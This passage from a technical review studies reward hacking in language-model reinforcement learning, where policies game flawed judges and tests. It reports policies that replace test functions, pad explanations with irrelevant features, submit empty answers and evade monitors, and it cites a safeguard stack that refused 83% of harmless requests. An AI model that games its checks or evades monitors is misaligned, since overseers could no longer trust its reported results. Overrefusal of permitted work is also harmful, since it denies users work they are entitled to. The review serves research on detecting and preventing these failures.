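| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, yet it accepts two thirds of the empty answers. A developer who checked only that agreement would have missed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4% of the empty answers on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%, with worst cases of 57.7% and 37.3%.

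Common ways to improve a judge didn't reliably help. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had few false accepts and good agreement, while the 32- and 72-billion versions accepted more empty answers. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion model's average false-accept rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

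Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference, worked much better for mathematics than for general reasoning. On grade-school problems, the 72-billion-parameter model's false-accept rate fell from 87.6% to zero. One possible explanation is that a capable judge, given the question, solves it and compares its own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that judges often need to see the question for such tasks.

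They also trained judges to resist being fooled. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labeled it wrong, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model is the last row of the table. An earlier model trained on the ordinary examples alone averaged 1.1%, so most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary verifier training. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

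Newer judges do better, but some still have the weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or misleading response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind at most 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B accepted nearly every kind rarely or never, but it accepted one response consisting only of a punctuation mark on 84.7% of the problems. A developer who tested only the other 13 kinds would have considered this judge safe.

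Judges of other tasks show the same uneven progress. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models as they enforce the rules of a role-playing game while players try to persuade them not to. GPT-5 failed in 14.3% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18.2% and GPT-5.5 in 7.2%.

A judge's reliability also depends on how its instructions are worded. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks and eight defenses on judges and found that robustness varied widely with both the prompt and the model. No model family was consistently robust, and no defense was best on all three of robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a long prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98.0%. An error rate therefore applies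 only to the model and prompt it was measured with, and a designer who changes either has to measure it again.

### Rules against models in mathematics

In mathematics, learned judges can be compared directly with a stricter checker, the rule-based verifier. This is a program that extracts the final answer and applies handwritten rules to decide whether it equals the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest collection. Such a program can reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". The three verifiers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms.

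Language models usually make the opposite mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems:

| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

Both tendencies have exceptions. One learned model in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. One rule-based verifier, by contrast, accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would have this effect. That tolerance may suit measurements, but it is wrong for a problem that asks for an exact whole number.

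Huang and colleagues combined rules with a learned judge by having a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. The policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone.

They then trained the small model specifically as a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse for use in reinforcement learning. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its acceptances became more reliable. But about 450 steps into reinforcement learning, the policy began producing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish, which the improved verifier accepted. The reward rose sharply, while the quality of the answers, as graded by GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6, hardly better than with the rules alone.

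Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that return a verdict without writing out any reasoning. One of these, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the responses in each of six main categories of misleading answer, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues argue that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues had models reason first, false accepts rose sharply for Qwen2.5-7B, which fits this argument, but fell for the 72-billion-parameter model, which does not. xVerify was also trained differently from the verifiers it beat, so the lack of written reasoning may not fully explain its results.

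Before its extra training, the small verifier also accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues offer a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

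$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

A pattern's exposure is $Npa$, where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of responses in which the starting policy produces the pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. The runs used 256 responses per step. If a pattern appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1$. A second pattern that appears in only 0.5% of responses, but which the judge accepts 90% of the time, has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy will probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

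To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges. Before 33 of the runs, they planted 14 patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it. The other three runs had no planted patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that contained it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

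Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs, and in five it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns were exploited at all, with an AUROC of 0.974 compared with 0.937 for the acceptance rate alone, so a designer who can measure only the judge still learns a good deal about which patterns are likely to be exploited.

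The result also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against the same two verifiers. The improved verifier accepted two of the main patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The original verifier accepted them on 13% and 37%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. That was the only one of the three runs in which any pattern's exposure exceeded the lowest level at which exploitation occurred elsewhere.

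All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved about 17% of the time. GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when few other attempts in its group succeed, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on these problems as on easy ones, where most attempts passed anyway. Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments suggest that the quality of the answers an exploit appears in also matters. Planted features that tended to appear in good answers anyway spread early, hundreds of steps before those that tended to appear in poor answers.

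Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four of these, a rule blocked one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four, while acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the earlier run, the policy moved to a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. The other six runs had just two planted patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with acceptance or with frequency, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

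The planting is the main limit on these results. Without it, the policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any first exploit in the study. None of the three runs without planting led to exploitation. In the main runs, the planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would normally get in by accident. The 12 successes also come from only three starting policies, so they aren't fully independent.

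Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later overtook the first, usually one that the judge accepted more often. The calculation needs a list of patterns to measure. Lyu and colleagues used 14 known patterns, all on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and they note that larger policies may find others.

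## What training does to a checker's errors

A checker's error rate depends on the outputs it grades, which change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key whose false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the solutions got stronger, even though no model was being trained to fool the verifier. It also rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A developer who measured the verifier's error rates on one model's solutions would have had the wrong rates for a better model, which is what reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

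Training also makes rewarded mistakes more frequent. The harm depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the checker's errors.

### The signal that random errors leave

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. Let $\alpha$ be the false-accept rate and $\beta$ the false-reject rate, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A right answer then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$, so the gap between them is

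$$J = (1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, that average is $\alpha + Jp$. Right answers score $J(1-p)$ above it and wrong ones score $Jp$ below it. With a perfect checker, these differences would be $1-p$ and $p$, so random errors shrink both to $J$ times their size. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a quarter of the answers are right, a right answer scores 0.525 above the average instead of 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the differences but not their signs.

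When $J$ is zero, passing is unrelated to correctness. When it is negative, training favors wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation broadly follow this pattern, although false accepts do more harm than false rejects. At $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of math problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though in theory $J = 0.4$ should only slow learning.

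The formula does not easily explain why a reward assigned at random, which has a $J$ of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The problems may have been in the Qwen model's training data, since it can complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text, while a Llama model can complete 3.8%. GRPO's cap on the size of updates may also amplify behaviors that the model already had. Either way, a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that the checker works.

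### When the policy can trigger the error

The derivation treats all wrong answers alike, but a checker usually accepts some kinds more readily than others. Suppose it accepts a share $a_k$ of the wrong answers of kind $k$, and that this kind makes up a share $s_k$ of the policy's wrong answers. The false-accept rate is then

$$\alpha = \sum_k s_k\,a_k$$

The checker fixes each $a_k$, but training changes each $s_k$. For example, a judge might make only one mistake, which is to accept any answer that contains a certain phrase. If 1% of the untrained policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, an audit will find $\alpha = 0.01$ and $J = 0.99$. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.05 on average, while an answer with the phrase always earns 1. Training therefore reinforces the phrase, and once 90% of the wrong answers contain it, $J$ has fallen to 0.1,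 although the judge has not changed. The exposure measure that Lyu and colleagues use combines the same two quantities to predict which pattern a policy will exploit first.

Gupta and Joshi summarize arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in the checker. With an accurate checker, the policy answered 85.6% of problems correctly after training. With a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word, the policy answered 0.6% correctly. When the trigger was instead a polite opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

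Chance also affects whether a policy collapses. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against the same judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly by submitting empty answers. A developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe.

Policies can also learn to avoid false rejects. When a checker rejected answers in English, policies began to answer in Chinese. This does little harm if the answers are still right. But when a checker rejects every correct answer in a subject, the policy can't improve in that subject.

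### Access-control rules with a known true score

In most of these experiments, researchers can only estimate how good each answer is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute this exactly. The task uses access-control policies, called rule lists here to avoid confusion with the policy in training. A rule list is an ordered list of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data, which makes 124,416 possible combinations. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining which features led to the decision.

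The exact checker tries every combination to find the "minimal sufficient reasons", which are sets of features that settle the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer do so if any one feature is removed. Precision is the share of the features an explanation cites that belong to at least one such set. Recall is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation cites. The true score is their F1, with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 0.375, recall is 1 and the score is 0.55.

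Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the checker in seven ways. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Choosing at random would give 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each version while the exact checker scored every explanation in the background. The true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

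| Checker that set the reward | Selection error | True score after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | Exploited |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | Exploited |
| Decision only: does the text state the right decision? | 0.453 | 0.714 | Stopped learning |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0.821 | Diluted |
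| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Lacks one rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | No harm |

The sufficiency checker has no penalty for irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite more of them. In the first run, the measured reward on new rule lists reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. The explanations didn't get longer, so a monitor that counted words to detect padding would have missed the extra features.

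The decision-only checker failed in a less obvious way. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so nearly all scored 1 and had an advantage of zero. In 137 of the 150 steps, the policy received no training signal. Its measured reward was perfect throughout, while its true score drifted slightly downward.

Random misreading lowered the measured reward more than the true score. At the 15% level, about 80% of explanations had at least one misread feature. The first run ended with a measured reward of 0.515 during training and a true score of 0.678 on new rule lists, which was still worse than before training.

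The language model judge did no measurable harm. This surprised Arunkumar and colleagues, because at the start of training it gave the policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Its inflated scores seem not to have mattered because it ranked explanations well, and GRPO only compares answers within a group. But this judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features that an explanation cited. The exact formula then calculated the score, including the penalty for irrelevant features. The result comes from one run and is weak evidence about judges that decide the whole reward.

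### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic checkers, which score explanations too high on average, do more damage than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. The first set of runs supports this only after an adjustment for the share of steps that produced a training signal. Without the adjustment, the recall-only checker and the checker that misreads 15% of features have almost the same selection error. Compared with exact training, the true score was 0.179 points lower with the recall-only checker, and 0.193 and 0.223 points lower in the two runs with the checker that misreads features.

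The replication provides stronger evidence. It used a training program rewritten in PyTorch, different settings, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The recall-only checker lowered the true score by 0.122 points, while 15% misreading lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and in seven by more than two standard errors.

The size of the damage didn't replicate. The sufficiency checker caused a loss of about 0.218 points in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Several planned tests, including changes to numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, failed to explain the difference. For Phi, a more capable starting model made the exploit more harmful, raising the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. An attempt to train an 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory, so the way the effect changes with scale is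 unknown.

They also converted 14 real access-control policies into the same format. Training on these didn't produce a usable measure of damage, because the model already explained most of the decisions well. In a separate test, models trained on the artificial rules explained decisions from five of the real policies. The model that had learned to pad cited nearly everything, yet it had the highest average F1 of the six models tested (0.779, against 0.728 for the untrained model). The differences between the averages are within the margin of error, but the average F1 didn't reveal the padding.

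### False accepts that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in tests. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained five pairs of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps each. In each pair, one copy was rewarded by the original tests and the other by the additional ones. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

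The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks graded by the additional tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for a harmless difference. False accepts made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be noise.

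Not all of these were real errors, because the additional tests also have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs counted as false accepts and judged 48% of them to be wrong, so the original tests did reward wrong code many times. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false accept, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the additional tests.

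The most likely reason the policy didn't exploit these errors is that they had little in common. In the access-control task, citing more features raises the reward on many different requests, and the policy can do it a little more at each step, but a wrong MBPP program earns reward only on the task whose tests miss its particular bug. On the task with the most persistent false accepts, the 55 genuinely wrong programs were all different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the tests seem to have selected existing errors rather than produced new ones.

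Other cases fit this explanation. In the puzzles of Helff and colleagues, listing trains by name was a shortcut that worked on puzzle after puzzle. For GPU kernels, a trick that fools the timer could work on every task, while a matrix of zeros passes only where the correct outputs are tiny. The timer therefore deserves more attention than the output check, even if an audit finds that it fails less often.

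An audit before training also predicted false accepts well here. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share of passing programs that failed the additional tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false accepts during training. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a good guide to errors during training when the policy has no general way to trigger them.

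Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then ran those for 800 steps, and found no growth in exploitation. But only one of the two longer experiments had enough data to detect a modest increase. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find a general weakness in the tests that these missed.

### What a flag should do

When a monitor flags a submission as an exploit, the designer can lower its reward, drop it from training (often called screening) or only record the flag for a later audit. These choices have different effects under GRPO. One example is a group of eight answers with one exploit, one honest success and six failures. The last column shows a second group, in which only the exploit passes.

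| What the flag does | Exploit's advantage | Honest success's advantage | Each failure's advantage | Exploit's advantage if the other seven fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
| Drops the exploit | None | +2.45 | −0.41 | None |
| Sets its reward to 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Sets its reward to −1 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0 | −2.65 |

Screening stops training from reinforcing the exploit but doesn't discourage it. A reward of zero discourages the exploit only if another answer in the group succeeds. On hard problems, where exploits are most likely, only a negative reward has any effect when no answer in the group succeeds honestly.

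Researchers compared penalties with screening on an open-source benchmark built from LeetCode programming problems. The benchmark's environment has a deliberate flaw that lets a submission replace the function that runs the tests. After training without a monitor, Qwen3-4B exploited the flaw in 79% of evaluation attempts. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained in an environment without the flaw, which the researchers hadn't expected.

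Screening did worse than penalties when the monitor was imperfect. Across all the monitors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run, with three runs per setting. Dropping flagged answers leaves less data in each update, so the few exploits the monitor misses have more influence. Screening also does nothing about closely related behavior, such as correct solutions that still replace the test function. But when the monitor wrongly flagged honest work, penalties reduced the model's programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points more than screening did.

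A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it prevented exploitation. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, eliminated exploitation even though the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the model learned the exploit in one of three runs. A Claude Haiku 4.5 judge was right about half the time, but penalties based on it gave some protection because it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits. Its many false rejects noticeably harmed the model's programming ability. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

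Penalties can also be too small. Suppose an exploit earns 1, the monitor catches a share $d$ of exploits, and each flag subtracts $\lambda$. The exploit earns $1 - d\lambda$ on average. To be worse than an honest attempt with an average reward of $m$, it needs

$$\lambda > \frac{1-m}{d}$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the exploit gets an average reward of 0.1, which is still more than honest attempts get on any problem that the policy honestly solves less than 10% of the time. The one penalty run that failed with the 90%-accurate monitor failed in a similar way. A few missed exploits raised the average reward for exploiting above the average for everything else.

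*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) directly tests the effect of penalty size. At each training step, a strong checker audited the eight groups with the lowest pass rates. When the checker's verdict simply replaced the original reward, 46.4% of late submissions were exploits, compared with 0.04% when detected exploits received a penalty instead. A heavy penalty didn't make up for auditing too few groups. At an audit budget of 0.1, exploitation fell to 2.0%, but rose to 10.2% by about step 40 and reached 44.9% soon after training resumed with a fresh optimizer.

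How well a penalty works depends on the monitor behind it. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and $\psi$ is a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and longer training, none of the passing programs cheated when the penalty used the study's own monitor. With a monitor based on the model's self-reports, 50.9% did, according to a separate GPT-5.4 judge. Policies trained with a penalty based on word frequencies also learned to evade it. Using several monitors can punish one behavior several times if they detect the same thing, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a language model remove overlapping penalties from its list.

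The main argument for only recording a monitor's flags is that the monitor may stop working once the policy trains against it. In the LeetCode benchmark, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over the runs in which exploitation took hold, but stayed about as accurate in the others. In one of the runs where accuracy fell, the policy's responses grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to show that the policy had learned to evade the monitor. Recording a flag doesn't stop the exploit, so it makes most sense when someone can pause the run and fix the environment.

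Developers can combine these options. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a judge examined every submission that passed the tests, and any it classed as a successful exploit received zero reward. Other judges only informed the developers. They checked groups with no successes to see whether the task was hard or the grading was broken, and suspicious successes to see whether the tests had gaps.

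## The arithmetic of combining verdicts

The judge in the Beam training run examined only submissions that had already passed the tests, so an exploit had to get past both. How much an extra gate helps depends on how many exploits it catches that the others miss. The table compares the three kinds of gate on seven classes of exploit.

| Exploit | Exact checker | Numerical test | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
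| Output wrong but within tolerance | Catches | Misses | May catch, from the code |
| Shortcut tied to the test inputs | Catches | Misses unless the inputs change | May catch |
| Lowered precision | Misses if the proof uses real numbers | Misses if the error is within tolerance | May catch, if the task states a precision |
| Cached output | Catches if the proof covers every starting state of memory | Misses unless the memory and inputs change between runs | May catch |
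| Altered timer or test files | Cannot address | Cannot address | May catch, if the record shows it |
| Vacuous specification | Misses | Catches if the output is wrong on the tested inputs | May catch, if it reads the specification |
| Text that persuades a judge | Unaffected | Unaffected | Misses |

Every class has at least one gate that can catch it, which is the basic reason to combine the gates. But most of the judge's entries are just "may catch". Only the judge has any chance of catching an altered timer, so three gates protect against it no better than the judge alone. An exploit can also belong to several classes. A matrix multiplication that secretly computes in 16 bits might pass a proof about real numbers, stay within the tolerance, and get past the judge with a comment that calls the conversion standard practice.

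### Rules for combining gates

Suppose that three gates each accept 10% of exploits and refuse 5% of honest, correct work, and that their errors are independent. The results depend heavily on the rule that turns three verdicts into one:

| Rule | Exploits accepted | Honest work refused | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 14.3% | None |
| Two of three must accept | 2.8% | 0.7% | None |
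| One acceptance is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% | None |
| Unanimous verdicts stand, the rest go to review | 0.1% | 0.01% | 27.0% of exploits, 14.3% of honest work |

Requiring every gate to accept is the same as giving every gate a veto, as long as each one returns yes or no. The two rules differ when an exact checker returns "undecided". That result blocks the submission if every gate must accept, but under the veto rule only a refutation blocks it, so the other gates determine the outcome.

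Accepting an answer that passes any one check makes sense when false rejects are the main problem. Huang and colleagues did this when they had a language model recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected. However, an exploit then needs to get past only one check.

False rejections add up quickly when any single check can reject an output. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a stack of seven defenses for a chat model refused 83% of harmless requests, while the strictest single defense refused 39%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that checkers written by language models err mainly by rejecting correct work. If a designer generates many such checkers and lets each one reject work on its own, the policy may have little honest reward to learn from.

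A weighted score adds up the verdicts. It might give 0.4 for a proof, 0.3 for passing the test and 0.3 for the judge's approval, and accept any total of at least 0.6. A legitimate program that the exact checker can't handle is then accepted if it passes the test and the judge approves it. But so is a program that the checker has refuted, which makes little sense if there is a counterexample. A designer can avoid this by rejecting every refuted program and using the weights only for the rest.

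Escalation sends disagreements or undecided cases to a person or a stronger checker. It can reduce both kinds of error, but an exploit that every gate accepts never reaches the reviewer. Escalation also makes error rates harder to interpret. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that approve or block the actions of AI agents. One judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if an escalation counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't, and the choice of how to count escalations reversed five of the study's conclusions. In training, an escalated submission still needs a reward, unless the designer drops it from the update.

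If the gates' errors overlap, the figures in the table change by very different amounts. When all three gates must accept, complete overlap would raise the share of exploits accepted from 0.1% to 10%, but would lower the share of honest work refused only from 14.3% to 5%.

### When gates miss the same exploit

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and reactor software safer by having several teams write the same program. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard.

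The same reasoning applies to gates. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a gate built by method A accepts exploit $x$, and let $\theta_B(x)$ be the same for method B. If developers build the two gates separately, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where the averages are over the exploits that the gates face. The product is the answer that independence would give, and the covariance is the correction. Eckhardt and Lee considered a single method, for which the covariance becomes the variance of $\theta$. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every exploit is equally hard to catch.

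In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to different methods, whose miss rates can have a negative covariance. Suppose half of the exploits alter the timer and half lower the precision. Gate A misses 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, and gate B does the reverse. Each gate alone misses 50% of the exploits, but only 9% get past both, compared with 25% if the gates missed exploits independently. In their review of this research, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn that nobody could at the time justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They also point out that a very different second method can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable than the first.

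*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defense problem, and each program ran on a million random inputs. All of them were correct more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only 126 or so joint failures, about a tenth as many.

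About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

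An invented case shows how a shared weakness limits the value of extra gates. Suppose that 5% of exploits get past every gate, and that each gate independently misses 5% of the rest. If all the gates must accept, the results are as follows:

| Number of gates | Exploits accepted | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 5.24% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 5.00% | 0.01% |

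With two gates, covariance accounts for 4.29 percentage points of the 5.24% false-accept rate. Adding a third gate lowers the rate by about a quarter of a point, and adding a fourth barely lowers it further. A developer who measured each gate separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the three-gate rate by a factor of 54.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If a share $b$ of wrong submissions passes every gate, no number of gates can improve the odds that an accepted submission is right by more than a factor of $1/b$, which is 20 in this case. Gates can also be much weaker than independence predicts when some wrong answers are only more likely to pass, not certain to. In another of the paper's calculations, each gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two gates' verdicts on the same wrong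 answer have a correlation of 0.3. If half of all answers are right, 4.7% of the answers that pass five gates are wrong, compared with the 0.24% that independence predicts.

Adding gates can make accepted work less trustworthy. If each gate independently rejects a third of honest submissions, only 3.9% of honest submissions pass all eight gates, while at least 5% of the exploits do. A submission that passes all eight is then more likely to be an exploit than one chosen at random before any checking.

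Eckhardt and Lee describe a different weakness of majority votes. If each judge accepts a certain exploit 60% of the time, a majority of three independent judges accepts it 65% of the time, and larger panels accept it even more often.

### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among language models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They did this for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was $\bar\varphi = 0.391$. A standard formula from survey research converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

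$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

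All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, or about 29. A rule that escalated every disagreement would have sent 681 items to review and missed these errors.

Using models from different developers didn't help much. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

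Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these "errors" are reasonable minority views. Such disagreement can't fully explain the result, because the panel was worth 1.99 votes on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli didn't test the panel on judging code, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The figure of 2.18 is a good reason to measure a panel's overlap, but it shouldn't be applied to a panel that judges GPU kernels.

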